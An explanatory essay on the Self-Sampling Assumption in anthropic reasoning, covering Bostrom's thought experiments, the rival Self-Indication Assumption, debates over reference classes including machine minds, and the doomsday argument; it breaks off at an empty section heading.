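# The Self-Sampling Assumption in anthropic reasoning and its implications for AI risk

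## The Self-Sampling Assumption and its rival, the Self-Indication Assumption

The Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA) is a rule for reasoning from the fact that you exist and from your place among everyone else who exists. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named it and gave it its fullest treatment in his 2002 book *Anthropic Bias*. The rule bears on the size of the universe, on the origin of life, and on how long humanity will last, and therefore on the risk of catastrophe from artificial intelligence.

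The rule concerns credences. A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability: someone with a credence of 0.7 in rain thinks rain 70% likely. Bayes' theorem fixes how a credence in a hypothesis H should change when evidence E comes in:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Evidence favours whichever hypothesis made it more likely, and how likely it was depends on how you obtained it. Bostrom's *A Primer on the Anthropic Principle* gives the example of a catch of a hundred fish, all longer than six inches. If the net cannot hold small fish, the catch is no evidence that the pond lacks them. An observation selection effect is the same sort of bias, but the filter is the observer's own existence, because observers can gather data only where they can live.

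SSA is Bostrom's general method for allowing for such effects. The rule is to form beliefs as though you had been picked at random from a certain group of observers, called your reference class. The results depend a good deal on who counts as an observer. SSA only sets certain conditional credences, namely how likely one should think it is that one is a particular observer, given that the world is a certain way. Bostrom does not posit an actual random process, such as a lottery of souls or a "time-travelling stochastic stork" that delivers people to random addresses.

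Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you still take into account what you already know. A Swede on the Stockholm subway with a Swedish passport should not conclude that he is probably American because there are more Americans. But if he didn't know which country had more people, finding himself Swedish would be some evidence that Sweden did.

### Dungeon

Bostrom first supports SSA with a set of thought experiments in *Thought Experiments Supporting the Self-Sampling Assumption*, the fourth chapter of the book. The simplest is Dungeon, in which the world consists of one hundred cells with one prisoner in each. Ninety cells are blue on the outside and ten are red. The prisoners know this, but none knows the colour of his own cell. Under SSA, a prisoner should have 90% credence that his cell is blue, and Bostrom reports that most people he asked agreed.

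Bostrom defends the answer with bets. If every prisoner follows SSA and bets on blue, ninety win, compared with about fifty if they toss coins. He recognizes that this defense is incomplete, because a rule can win more bets without being one that anybody could sensibly adopt. A list that correctly told Harry Smith to bet red, Geraldine Truman to bet blue, and so on for every prisoner would win all hundred bets. But the prisoners can't tell that list from the many wrong ones, and the average list wins no more bets than tossing coins. A cruder rule, to be certain of blue whenever most cells are blue, also wins ninety bets. But a prisoner who is certain will stake any sum at any odds, and if his cell is red he can never learn this by Bayes' theorem, since no evidence can raise a credence of zero.

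The remaining argument is about betting. Suppose the prisoners, who all have the same evidence, all put the same value on a ticket that pays $1 if its holder is in a blue cell. If they value it at 95 cents, a bookmaker can sell one to each of them, collect $95 and pay out $90. If they value it at 85 cents, he can buy the same tickets from them for $85 and collect $90. The group avoids a sure loss only if they value the ticket at 90 cents. A loss for the group isn't necessarily a loss for any particular prisoner, so Bostrom also needs to argue that a prisoner who went through the experiment many times, betting against a shrewd bookmaker, would expect to lose at any other odds.

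How the prisoners came to be in their cells makes no difference, so long as they know nothing about the process that would reveal the colour. They could have been there since birth or since the beginning of the universe, and they need not live at the same time. Bostrom borrows a case from the philosopher John Leslie in which three people receive an emerald in one century and five thousand receive one several centuries later. If you have an emerald and don't know the date, you should bet on the later century.

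### Freak observers

The second line of support comes from cosmology, and it is the stronger one because science would not work without some rule like SSA. In *Anthropic Principles*, the third chapter, Bostrom starts from the view that the universe is probably infinite. Black holes emit matter at random as they evaporate, and there is a tiny but nonzero probability that this matter forms a human brain in any given state, including the state of reading an instrument that does not exist. Chance collisions in a gas cloud could also produce such a brain. Bostrom calls these brains freak observers. In an infinite universe with infinitely many black holes, someone makes every possible human observation.

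Suppose two theories both describe a universe big enough for this problem to arise. On the first, the microwave radiation that fills the sky has a temperature of 2.7 kelvin, which is the measured value. On the second, the temperature is 3.1 kelvin. If the evidence is only that someone observes 2.7, both theories give it a probability of practically 1, so Bayes' theorem leaves our credences in them practically unchanged. If we always describe evidence this way, no telescope observation could count for or against either theory. The argument doesn't depend on anything specific to cosmology, so in a big enough universe no observation would bear on any empirical question.

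Earlier principles do not rule out this conclusion. Brandon Carter, who coined the term "anthropic principle" in 1974, held that what we observe must be compatible with our presence as observers. But freak observers arise even in universes hostile to ordinary life, so Carter's principle excludes almost nothing.

SSA replaces "someone observes 2.7" with "I observe 2.7", and sets the probability of that equal to the share of observers who do. If the first theory is true, nearly everyone who measures the radiation gets 2.7. If the second is true, only freak observers and people with faulty equipment do. If that share is one in a trillion, for example, a reading of 2.7 favours the first theory by about a trillion to one, so astronomers can again use the measurement as evidence. In the chapter *The Self-Sampling Assumption in Science*, Bostrom argues that several sciences already use SSA, or something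 much like it, implicitly. However, a share of an infinite population has no clear meaning, and Bostrom sets the infinite case aside here, so strictly his method covers only universes that are finite and very large.

### Incubator

Dungeon and the freak observers are good reasons to think that a reasoner needs some assumption of typicality, but they do not show that it has to be SSA. In Dungeon there are a hundred prisoners under every hypothesis. SSA and the Self-Indication Assumption give different answers when the hypotheses disagree about how many observers exist.

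Bostrom's test case for this is Incubator. In an otherwise empty world, a machine tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the machine creates a black-bearded man and a white-bearded man in separate rooms. If it lands tails, the machine creates only a black-bearded man. The rooms are dark, and everyone in them knows the set-up. You are in one of the rooms. What should your credence in tails be, and what should it be after the lights come on and you see that your beard is black?

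Bostrom shows that answering 1/2 both times is incoherent, even though the coin is fair. A white beard would have proved heads. If one of the two things you might see in the mirror would raise your credence in heads, the other must lower it, so a black beard has to move you towards tails. Credences should normally match known chances, a rule philosophers call the Principal Principle, but the rule doesn't apply when you have further relevant information, such as the color of your beard here.

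Under SSA you start at 1/2. Given tails, the only observer has a black beard, so the probability that yours is black is 1. Given heads, one observer in two has a black beard, so the probability is 1/2. Bayes' theorem then gives

P(tails | black) = (1 × 1/2) / (1 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 2/3

The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) changes the starting point. In Bostrom's formulation, the fact that you exist is a reason to "favor hypotheses according to which many observers exist" over those with few, other things being equal. In its exact form the boost is proportional to the number. Heads yields two observers and tails one, so in the dark your credence in heads should be 2/3 and in tails 1/3. The black beard then pulls you back:

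P(tails | black) = (1 × 1/3) / (1 × 1/3 + 1/2 × 2/3) = 1/2

| Credence in tails | In the dark | After seeing a black beard |
|---|---|---|
| Naïve view | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| SSA alone | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| SSA with SIA | 1/3 | 1/2 |

SIA thus gives the same figure as the naïve view, but by coherent reasoning. Much of SIA's appeal is that the same cancellation, on a larger scale, removes the doomsday argument, in which one infers from our early place in the order of human births that few people will follow us.

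Bostrom presents SIA as something a reasoner adds to SSA. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who wrote a four-part series in favour of SIA in 2021, thinks this presentation undersells it. In the first part, *Learning from the fact that you exist*, he states the two principles as rivals. For any possible world, let n be the number of people in your epistemic situation, meaning they have the same evidence as you and so might, for all you can tell, be you. Let r be the number of people in your reference class in that world. SIA multiplies your prior credence in the world by n, while SSA multiplies it by n/r. Adding SIA to SSA in Bostrom's way means multiplying by r and then by n/r, so r cancels. Both presentations therefore give the same result, but on Carlsmith's, a believer in SIA never needs a reference class.

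The formulas also show why Bostrom's first two arguments cannot be used to choose between the principles. Suppose God creates ten people whichever way a fair coin lands. On heads, one gets a red jacket and nine get blue ones; on tails, all ten get red. You see that yours is red. Under SIA, you weight heads and tails by the number of people with red jackets (one and ten), and under SSA by the fraction (one tenth and one). Both give a credence of 1/11 in heads. The principles agree whenever r is the same in every world, because dividing by it doesn't change the relative weights.

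### The Presumptuous Philosopher

Bostrom's main objection to SIA is a thought experiment set in 2100. Physicists have narrowed the theory of everything down to two candidates that fit the evidence equally well. The first implies that the universe contains a trillion trillion observers, and the second implies a trillion trillion trillion. The physicists plan a simple experiment to decide between them. A philosopher who accepts SIA tells them the experiment is unnecessary, because our existence already makes the second theory, with a trillion times as many observers, a trillion times more likely. Bostrom thinks the philosopher's confidence is clearly unjustified, and that if SIA fails here, it also fails in Incubator.

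In Incubator, seeing a black beard offset the boost that SIA had given to heads. The philosopher has no such evidence to offset his boost. He would need to know his place in the order of all observers in the cosmos, and nobody knows how many came before us elsewhere. The same problem arises in small cases. If heads produces a million people instead of two but has only a one in a thousand chance of coming up, SIA still puts your credence in heads at about 99.9% before the lights come on. And if one hypothesis has infinitely many observers and the other finitely many, SIA makes you certain of the infinite one, although Bostrom considers which is true an open scientific question that nobody can settle by reasoning alone.

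The physicist Ken Olum accepts the philosopher's conclusion but tries to soften it with an analogy. A stranger offers to pay you ten dollars tomorrow for one dollar today, and you refuse. He raises the offer to ten million, and you still refuse, which suggests that you trust such promises less as they grow. Perhaps we should similarly consider theories of very large universes unlikely in proportion to their size, in which case the physicists were wrong to start at even odds.

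Bostrom and Ćirković's reply in *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption* is persuasive on this point. Scientists value simple assumptions, and cosmologists readily posit vast amounts of space. The paper also returns to the philosopher in a second story, where the two theories agree on the size of the universe but one has a trillion times as many observers, so a penalty on size makes no difference. The philosopher bets ten thousand dollars against one thousand on the crowded universe, and loses when an experiment indicates the sparse one. The experiment has a one-in-a-million chance of misleading, so his credence in the sparse universe rises only from one in a trillion to about one in a million, and he bets again. One could penalise theories for their number of observers instead of their size, but that would cancel the boost SIA gives to theories with more observers.

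The lost bets add less to the objection than they seem to, because a story in which the philosopher loses nearly assumes that SIA is wrong. If SIA is correct, he had only about one chance in a million of losing, nearly all of it from the chance that the experiment would mislead. The objection's force comes from how confident he is. Carlsmith (2021), in *SIA > SSA, part 4*, grants that this result is bad but suggests that it may still be worth accepting for the sake of a simple theory whose competitors do worse. He also points out that nobody should be certain of SIA, so nobody should be quite as confident as the philosopher.

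His better reply is that SSA produces presumptuous philosophers of its own. Suppose we know that Earth lies at the exact centre of a finite universe, and the only question is whether the surrounding space holds a trillion trillion observers or a trillion trillion trillion, all of whom can tell that they are not at the centre. None of them could be us, so n is the same on both theories, and a believer in SIA waits for the experiment. But if those distant observers belong to our reference class, r is a trillion times larger on the second theory. SSA then makes the smaller universe a trillion times more likely, and a believer in SSA tells the physicists that they needn't run the experiment. Since both principles yield enormous confidence without an experiment, though in different circumstances, it is hard to treat the Presumptuous Philosopher as a reason to prefer SSA.

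### What SSA costs

Olum (2000), in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, traces the disagreement to whether we should reason about people who might have existed as we do about people who do exist. He imagines that God tosses a coin and creates ten people in numbered rooms on heads, or a thousand on tails. You find that your room is one of the first ten. Your credence in heads should now be 0.99 under SSA but 1/2 under SIA.

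To decide between them, Olum replaces God with an experimenter who has a very large pool of volunteers. In one design, she draws ten people on heads or a thousand on tails, all at random. You are then a hundred times more likely to be chosen on tails, and everyone agrees that SIA gives the right figures. In the other design, she always includes you and draws only the others at random. Being chosen then gives you no evidence about the coin, and SSA gives the right figures. Olum thinks that coming into existence is like the first design, because everyone in the rooms can reason that way, whereas only people with a guaranteed place can reason as in the second. To reason as SSA requires, you must suppose that God was bound to create you in particular.

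Bostrom answers that only actual observers think of themselves as a sample. A volunteer whom the experimenter passes over can find that out in the waiting room, but you could never have discovered that you did not exist. Olum replies that this does not help, because people in the numbered rooms can also see that they were chosen, and in the first design being chosen is still evidence for tails. Most of the dispute comes down to this exchange, and neither analogy settles it, because an experimenter can choose only among people who exist.

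Olum has two further objections that do not depend on the analogy. One is that SSA makes your credence jump abruptly. If tails produces ten billion people and heads produces some smaller number N, then under SIA your credence in heads, before you learn anything else, shrinks smoothly towards zero as N does. Under SSA it stays at 1/2 until N reaches one, then drops to zero when N is zero.

The other complaint is more damaging. Suppose a nearby star has a 90% chance of exploding, which would devastate Earth but leave many survivors. Humanity resolves to colonise space if, and only if, the star explodes. If colonisation would multiply the total number of humans by a thousand, an explosion would put us among the first tiny fraction of our species. SSA, with all humans as the reference class, then cuts the odds of an explosion from 9:1 to 9:1000, a probability of less than 1%. Making the plan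 therefore seems to make the explosion less likely, even if the star has already exploded and the light has yet to arrive. Bostrom discovered such cases himself and argues that they are less paradoxical than they look, but Olum finds it easier to reject the reasoning that leads to them.

SIA has no comparable problem with the star, since the number of people in our present situation is the same whether or not it explodes. Its worst problem, as Carlsmith admits, is that it makes you certain the universe is infinite and then gives you no clear way to choose between infinite universes. SSA, by contrast, rules out any hypothesis that puts infinitely many people in your reference class but only finitely many in your situation, because n/r is then zero.

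Bostrom calls his first statement of SSA a preliminary formulation and compares it to Wittgenstein's ladder, which the reader climbs and then kicks away. Later in the book he replaces it with a principle about observer-moments, the brief time-segments of an observer, and allows a person's reference class to change with what that person knows at the time. Bostrom and Ćirković argue that this flexibility lets one reject SIA and still resist the doomsday argument. It also makes the conclusions depend heavily on the choice of reference class, and Carlsmith complains that nobody has given a principled account of that choice.

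## The reference class: which observers count

For many questions, the choice of reference class makes no difference. Suppose that in Dungeon, ten of the ninety blue cells hold polar bears instead of prisoners. You know you are not a polar bear, so your credence that your cell is blue should be 80/90, whether or not your reference class includes the bears. You would reach the same figure if those cells held people with a birthmark on the right calf, who plainly belong in your reference class, and you had checked that you don't have one. The choice of class starts to matter when the rival hypotheses imply different numbers of observers.

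### Men, rocks and machines

*Thought Experiments Supporting the Self-Sampling Assumption* isolates the effect with a variant of Incubator. The incubator creates a black-bearded man in Room 1 whichever way the coin lands. If the coin lands heads, the incubator also puts some thing x in Room 2. You learn that you are in Room 1. What should your credence in heads be?

If x is another man, the case is the same as the original Incubator, and SSA again gives a credence in heads of 1/3. If x is a rock, nobody could have found himself in Room 2, so you are certain to be in Room 1 however the coin lands, and your credence in heads stays at 1/2. The credence you should have in heads therefore depends on what sort of thing would be in Room 2, even though you know you are not there.

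Bostrom leaves out the rock because it cannot bet or be wrong, so the betting arguments for SSA don't apply to it, and because nobody could be unsure whether he was the man or the rock. By the same tests, the class has to include people who are quite different from you. John Leslie imagines a plan to rear three humans of one sex in one century and five thousand of the other sex many centuries later. If you are one of these people and learn that you are female, you should conclude that the large batch was almost certainly female. This inference works only if both sexes are in the same reference class.

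Now suppose that x is a machine mind. If it understands the set-up and can bet and be wrong, it passes the betting test, which suggests a credence in heads of 1/3. The uncertainty test is harder to apply, because whether you could wonder if you were the machine depends on how closely its experience resembles yours. Bostrom left the question open. He listed superintelligent computers and posthumans among the possible borderline cases, along with chimpanzees, Neanderthals and people who happen not to think of applying SSA, though he added that perhaps nothing can be too clever to count. The answer matters more when there are more machine minds. Suppose heads adds a million of them instead of one. Your credence in heads should then be 1/2 if they don't count and about one in a million if they do.

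There may be no exact line between observers and everything else. In *Anthropics without Reference Classes*, the essayist Tomasik asks whether a short computer program that prints one of its own variables is an observer, or whether two mirrors facing each other are. He thinks any sharp cutoff would be as arbitrary as one for consciousness. A vague boundary is a problem in the case of the million machines, because a great deal depends on where it lies.

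Burock (2025), in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, asks why SSA should be limited to observers at all. Suppose you have a green ball that came from a group of either three or five thousand, and you know nothing about how it reached you. You would put the probability that it came from the larger group at 5,000/5,003, the same answer that the owners of Leslie's emeralds get from SSA. Burock concludes that anyone who reserves this reasoning for observers must either explain what makes observers metaphysically special or drop the restriction. A more modest reply is that SSA concerns what a reasoner should think about himself, and rocks don't reason. But this leaves open how similar to you another reasoner has to be to belong in your reference class.

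### Choosing the class to suit the question

Leslie thought the vagueness was harmless because choosing a different class just means asking a different question. If you draw a ball from an urn to estimate how many are red, you can decide whether pink counts as red, as long as you are consistent. Similarly, he thought, you could count three-armed or godlike descendants as human if you wanted to know how long humans in that broad sense would last, or leave them out if you didn't.

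Bostrom shows that this does not work, using an example about DNA. Suppose you are convinced that humanity and the group of people who know that Francis Crick and James Watson discovered the structure of DNA will die out at the same moment, and your credence that this will happen before 2100 is 25%. You then update on how early you come in your reference class, since an early place is more likely in a small class than in a large one. Suppose, for illustration, that survival past 2100 would multiply the total number of humans by ten, but the number who know about Crick and Watson by a hundred, because that group only began in 1953. Your credence in extinction before 2100 then rises to 77% if your reference class is all humans, but to 97% if it is the people who know about Crick and Watson, even though you are convinced that both groups will die out together.

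Leslie considered narrow reference classes such as everyone born in the week of your birth or later. You are extremely early in that class, which might seem to give you grounds for thinking that humanity would end that same week. Leslie replied that your initial credence in this should be too tiny for the argument to make it credible. That reply does not help with the DNA example, where the initial credence is 25% whichever class you use.

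The proposal also fails for haemophilia. Gene therapy might eliminate the condition long before humanity dies out. A person with haemophilia would then come later among all haemophiliacs than if the condition lasted as long as the species. But it would be odd if having haemophilia gave you a special reason to expect the therapy to succeed.

### Adam and Eve

One way to avoid such arbitrary choices is to always use the universal class, which contains every intelligent observer who will ever exist. Bostrom tests it on Adam and Eve, the first two humans, who know that they will have billions of descendants if they have a child. Otherwise, they are the only two people there will ever be. A serpent tells them that they can embrace without worrying, because if Eve conceives, they will have been the first two of billions of people, which SSA makes extremely improbable. Starting from roughly even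 odds, Eve must conclude that her risk of pregnancy is less than one in a billion, whatever she knows about human reproduction.

In another version, Adam is tired of hunting. He and Eve, who now have an infallible way of producing a child, firmly resolve to have one unless a wounded deer limps past their cave that morning. Ordinarily, the chance of this is one in ten thousand. If having a child would lead to a total of two billion people, SSA with the universal class changes the odds from about 10,000 to 1 against the deer appearing to about 100,000 to 1 in favour. Olum's example, in which a plan to colonise space seemed to make a star less likely to explode, has the same structure.

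Bostrom argues that SSA doesn't imply that Adam has magical powers, though it seems to. We know that many people were born after Adam, so if he had tried it, almost certainly no deer would have come. Adam doesn't know about these people. For him, his resolution is a sign that a deer will come, just as a falling barometer is a sign of rain without causing it. He reasons correctly from his evidence but is unlucky, like the prisoners in the red cells.

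The defence removes the appearance of magic, but it is still rational for Adam to expect his deer and for Eve to dismiss the risk of pregnancy. Bostrom finds this repugnant enough to look for a better theory, though he admits he has no further argument against someone who accepts it.

### Observer-moments

Bostrom's solution starts from the fact that you can be unsure what time it is as well as who you are. In the book's tenth chapter, *Observation Selection Theory*, he replaces SSA with the Strong Self-Sampling Assumption (SSSA), which applies the same idea to observer-moments instead of whole observers. Under SSSA, you reason as if your current observer-moment were randomly selected from all the observer-moments in its reference class.

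His first example is Mr. Amnesiac, the only observer who ever exists. He spends two hours in Room 1 and then one hour in Room 2. Posters in both rooms explain the set-up, but he cannot remember how long he has been anywhere. At any time, his credence that he is in Room 1 should be 2/3. The answer is the same whether an observer-moment lasts five seconds or five minutes, as long as all of them are equally long.

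Bostrom suggests measuring that length in subjective time, meaning the amount of thought and experience that takes place. If two similar minds run on two computers, one with twice the clock rate of the other, the mind on the faster computer has twice as many observer-moments per second. If both run for an hour and you know only that you are one of them, your credence that you are on the faster computer should be 2/3. The rest of the theory doesn't depend on this suggestion. In a footnote, he also wonders whether clearer or more intense moments should count for more, but leaves the question open.

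With observer-moments, one person can belong to different reference classes at different times. In a third version of Incubator, everyone spends an hour in the dark and then an hour with the lights on. Each person has one observer-moment in each hour, so there are four on heads and two on tails. On either outcome, there is exactly one observer-moment in which the person knows they have a black beard. If all the observer-moments belong to one class, the probability of being that one is 1/4 on heads and 1/2 on tails, and your credence in heads after seeing a black beard is 1/3, as under SSA. If its class instead contains only observer-moments in which the person knows they have a black beard, the probability is 1 on both outcomes, and your credence in heads is 1/2.

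Eve can narrow her reference class in the same way. Her descendants will know whether she conceived, so their observer-moments differ from hers on the very question she is asking. If she excludes those observer-moments, her being one of the first two people is not surprising, and her risk of pregnancy is the ordinary medical one.

In Incubator, this method gives a credence of 1/2 in the dark and 1/2 after you see a black beard. These are the naïve view's answers, which Bostrom had earlier shown to be incoherent. He replies that his proof assumed that you only gain information when the lights come on, but that you also lose some, because you can no longer say "I am now in the dark", and "this observer-moment" now refers to a different one.

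Even so, the result is uncomfortable. In the dark, your credence in tails conditional on having a black beard is still 2/3, so you would pay up to 67 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar on tails, with a refund if your beard is white. Once you saw that your beard was black, you would be willing to sell the same ticket for 50 cents, and you could have predicted this when you bought it. Bostrom claims only that separate classes are permissible, so someone who finds this change of mind worse than the conclusion about Adam's deer can keep the universal class.

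### How small the class can be

The reasoning that lets Eve leave out her descendants could also let her leave out everyone she can tell apart from herself. This gives the minimal class, which contains only observer-moments that are subjectively indistinguishable from your own, meaning that you can't tell which of them you are in. Someone with a sore toe can tell that he is not someone with a sore finger, so their observer-moments belong to different classes. The rule is simple and avoids the paradox of Adam and Eve.

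Bostrom rejects the minimal reference class because of a case he calls Blackbeards and Whitebeards. There are three rooms with one person in each. On the first theory, two have black beards and one has a white beard. On the second, one has a black beard and two have white beards. The theories are initially equally likely, everyone can see his own beard, and yours is black. If all three people are in your class, the probability of a black beard is 2/3 on the first theory and 1/3 on the second, so your credence in the first theory should rise to 2/3. Under the minimal class, everyone in your class has a black beard by definition, so the probability is 1 on both theories and your credence stays at 1/2, which is clearly wrong. So a narrow enough class can change the answer even when both theories have the same number of observers.

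The minimal class also brings back the problem of freak observers. Everyone in our class measures the background radiation at 2.7 kelvin whatever its true temperature, so cosmologists cannot test their theories. Bostrom explains in the last chapter, *Observation Selection Theory Applied*, that the problem is solved by widening the class slightly to include observer-moments that differ a little from ours. If the true temperature is 2.7 kelvin, observations cluster tightly around ours, and a large share of the class sees exactly what we see. If it is 3.1, the only observers who see anything close to 2.7 are freak observers and people with faulty readings. Their observations are scattered, so a much smaller share of the class sees exactly what we see.

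The class must therefore be wider than the minimal one, and narrower than the universal one if we want to avoid the Adam and Eve paradox. Many classes lie between these limits, and Bostrom uses this range to judge anthropic arguments, treating them as scientifically rigorous to the extent that every reasonable class gives the same result. By this standard, the conclusion that we are not freak observers is very solid. Arguments that work only with a very inclusive class are weak, and he considers it "a very strong assumption" to put ourselves in the same class as distant descendants whose minds may run on different computational structures.

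He suspects that the choice of reference class will always be partly subjective, and he compares it to the choice of prior credences. Reasonable people can start with different credences about the world, within limits, so perhaps they can also use different reference classes.

In *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, the statistician Neal (2006) rejects the comparison between reference classes and priors. A prior expresses a belief about what the world is like, but a reference class doesn't, so it is hard to see why it should affect what we conclude about the world. If you and I disagreed about how plausible large universes are, we could argue about that, but if I included chimpanzees in the reference class and you didn't, it is unclear what we would be arguing about.

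Neal also shows that observers with the same evidence can disagree if they use different reference classes. He imagines two types of observer, each with at most one companion, who is of the other type. Suppose the types are humans and machines, with ten of each on theory A, and ten humans and a hundred machines on theory B. You are a human with a machine companion, and the two of you share everything you know. If your class is humans, having a companion is no evidence for either theory, because every human has one on both. If your companion's class is machines, it should favour theory A by ten to one, because only one machine in ten has a companion on theory B, and the two of you would still disagree after any amount of discussion. With both types in one class, you would both favour theory A by 5.5 to 1. For companions to agree under SSA, then, they must share a class, but choosing the class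 that way requires knowing in advance who ought to agree.

### Conditioning on everything you know

Neal's own proposal, Full Non-indexical Conditioning, doesn't use a reference class. You condition on the fact that someone exists with all your memories, down to the name of your kindergarten teacher, but not on the fact that this person is you.

He illustrates the method with an experiment that is equally likely to have any number of subjects from one to twenty. You are a subject, and you toss a coin three times and get heads, tails, tails. If you knew only that some subject got this sequence, twenty subjects would be about seven times as likely as one. But you also know that this subject has your hair colour, your schooling and your opinion of rice pudding. The chance that any one subject matches all this is tiny, so the chance that someone does is almost exactly proportional to the number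 of subjects, and twenty subjects are twenty times as likely as one. You would get the same figure by reasoning that you were more likely to be recruited for a larger experiment.

In the Incubator variant, the method gives heads a credence of 1/2 whether x is a man, a rock or a machine, because someone with your memories is in Room 1 on either outcome. In ordinary cases it gives the same results as SSA and SIA combined, so it favours theories with more observers. Neal accepts this when two theories posit universes of the same size but with different densities of observers, but he thinks no clear conclusion follows when the universes differ in size.

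The method has a worse problem with very large universes. A big enough universe is practically certain to contain someone with exactly your memories, whatever its laws. As Tomasik points out, the evidence then has a probability of 1 on every theory, so it cannot help us choose between them. The minimal class failed for the same reason. Neal restricts his argument to universes that probably do not contain exact duplicates of anyone, and warns against relying on thought experiments with fantastic assumptions. But this restriction is hard to justify, because the method itself favours larger universes, up to the size at which it stops working.

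Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, reintroduce sampling. In their method, Full Indexical Conditioning, the evidence is that a particular person, Alice, exists and is the one selected from a population. They accept that this requires a reference class, but argue that any sufficiently large class gives the same substantive conclusions.

Their example is about the populations of Wales and the USA. Alice was born in Wales. She has spent her life in a jail cell and never learned how many people either country has. Let N be a country's population and ε the tiny probability that any given Welsh person has exactly Alice's characteristics. With the two countries together as the class, the probability of her evidence is

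(N<sub>Wales</sub> × ε) × 1 / (N<sub>Wales</sub> + N<sub>USA</sub>)

The first factor is the probability that Alice exists, and the second is the probability that she is selected if she does. Since ε is a constant, the result is proportional to the Welsh share of the combined population. If she starts by considering every share equally likely, her credence that Wales has the larger population rises from 1/2 to 3/4. Wales actually has the smaller population, but one birthplace is weak evidence, and a census would far outweigh it.

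Enlarging the class to the whole of the United Kingdom and North America changes the denominator to N<sub>UK</sub> + N<sub>NA</sub>. The Welsh share of this larger population equals the original factor, the Welsh share of Wales and the USA combined, multiplied by the share of the larger population that lives in those two countries. If Alice's prior beliefs about these two shares are independent, she can deal with them separately, and she reaches the same conclusion about Wales and the USA as before.

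A class can still be too small. To estimate what fraction of the United Kingdom is Welsh, Alice needs a class at least as large as the United Kingdom. If she includes only herself, she has no population to take a fraction of, and her reasoning reduces to Neal's method. For Brewer and colleagues, a reference class is just a set of things that one of its members can represent, and a rock could represent other rocks. They therefore think we can reason about life in the universe without knowing whether ants, dogs or large language models are conscious.

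The Wales example works because the share living in the two countries need not give Alice any information about how they compare with each other. In Incubator, the corresponding share does depend on the coin. If x is a machine mind in the class, the man in Room 1 is half of the class on heads and all of it on tails. Your credence in heads is then 1/3, while leaving the machine out gives 1/2. Adding the rock to the class would also change the answer from 1/2 to 1/3, so anyone who insists on the larger class needs a reason to include the machine but not the rock. Brewer and colleagues offer intuitive arguments for their claim and leave the formal theory of reference classes to later work.

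## The doomsday argument and extinction by AI

The total number of observers who will ever exist depends heavily on what happens to humanity. It might be 200 billion people if we die out within a few centuries, but could be many trillions if our descendants spread through the galaxy. According to the doomsday argument, which applies SSA to this difference, our early place in the order of births should make us much more confident that humanity will end soon.

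Brandon Carter thought of the doomsday argument first but did not publish it. John Leslie, who had heard rumours of Carter's idea, published the first clear account in 1989. The physicist Richard Gott developed another version independently and published it in 1993.

### Gott's version

Gott's method applies to anything you observe at a moment that has no special place in its history. There is a 95% chance that this moment falls in the middle 95% of the thing's lifetime. That middle portion starts when 1/40 of the lifetime has passed and 39/40 remains, and it ends when 39/40 has passed and 1/40 remains. You can therefore be 95% confident that the thing's future will last between 1/39 and 39 times as long as its past.

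Gott saw the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. His 50% interval for its remaining life, from a third of its age to three times its age, was about 3 to 24 years, and the wall fell in 1989. For a human species about 200,000 years old, as Olum reports, Gott's 95% interval runs from 5,100 to 7.8 million more years. Counting births instead of years allows for population growth. With 60 billion births so far, the 95% interval is 1.5 billion to 2.3 trillion more births.

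Bostrom rejects Gott's version of the doomsday argument because it ignores everything we know except how long something has already lasted. Gott took Stonehenge to be 3,868 years old, so his method gives it a 97.5% chance of standing for at least another 99 years. Someone who knows that their friends plan to blow it up tonight with a truck full of explosives should not believe that figure. We likewise know a good deal about what threatens humanity.

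### Leslie's version

Leslie's version uses this knowledge to set the prior credences. Suppose that the total number of humans who will ever live is either 200 billion or 200 trillion. From ordinary evidence about war, disease, asteroids and new technology, you give the smaller total a credence of 5% and the larger one 95%. You then take into account your birth rank, which is about 60 billion. Under SSA, with all humans as the reference class, you had one chance in 200 billion of having exactly this rank if the total is smaller, and one in 200 trillion if it is larger. The smaller total made your rank a thousand times more likely, so

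P(smaller total | rank) = (1,000 × 0.05) / (1,000 × 0.05 + 1 × 0.95) ≈ 0.98

The reasoning is the same as for drawing a ball from an urn. Suppose one urn holds ten numbered balls and another holds a million. You pick an urn by tossing a coin, draw a ball at random, and get number 7. You should be about 99.999% confident that you picked the urn with ten balls. Knowing more about the ball, such as its weight or chemical make-up, would not weaken this inference. Likewise, knowing much more about ourselves than our birth ranks does not weaken the doomsday argument.

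The argument changes credences by a certain factor, so the posterior depends on the prior. With a prior of one in ten thousand for the smaller total, the posterior would be only about 9%. If everyone who ever lives guesses that they are not among the first tenth of all humans, 90% of them will be right, so the fact that a Cro-Magnon who reasoned this way would have been badly wrong is not a good objection to the argument.

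Since the priors come from ordinary evidence and the rest is Bayes' theorem, the argument depends on four assumptions:

- SSA applies even when we don't know how many observers there will be.
- Past and future humans belong in the same reference class.
- Nobody who belongs in that class is missing from the calculation.
- SIA is false.

### Applying SSA to an unknown population

In Incubator, you can ask what you should have believed in the dark, before you knew the colour of your beard. The equivalent in the doomsday argument would be a state in which you know all the evidence about threats to humanity but have no idea of your birth rank. Such a state is hard to describe, because anyone who knows about nuclear weapons and AI already knows roughly when they live.

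Bostrom considers one attempt to defend the analogy between the doomsday argument and Incubator, and shows why it fails. If humanity is one of a million similar species, you don't know your place among all observers, so perhaps you should treat yourself as a random one. But you still know that about 60 billion humans came before you. A sceptic can admit that he doesn't know where humanity comes in the order of species and still deny that he should consider himself equally likely to have any place within humanity. Bostrom leaves this gap open, so the argument may persuade someone who already finds the analogy natural, but it gives others no compelling reason to accept it.

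*Against Self-Location* (2024) raises a broader doubt. If no way of assigning such credences is rationally compelling, and no observation can check them, it is unclear why anyone should follow SSA as a rule of method. The objection does not apply to uses such as treating yourself as a random driver to predict how fast cars move in different lanes.

Olum objects to the consequences of applying SSA here. As in his example of the exploding star, SSA implies that a gambler who will spend any winnings on space colonies should expect to lose more often than the odds on fair dice would indicate. He also points out that on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, both outcomes of a quantum coin toss occur, in different branches. If such a toss decided between a small population and a large one, both populations would exist, and even defenders of the doomsday argument agree that the argument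 would not apply. Our estimate of the risk would then depend on how we interpret quantum mechanics, even though the interpretation seems irrelevant to whether a disaster will happen.

### Who is in the class, and who is missing

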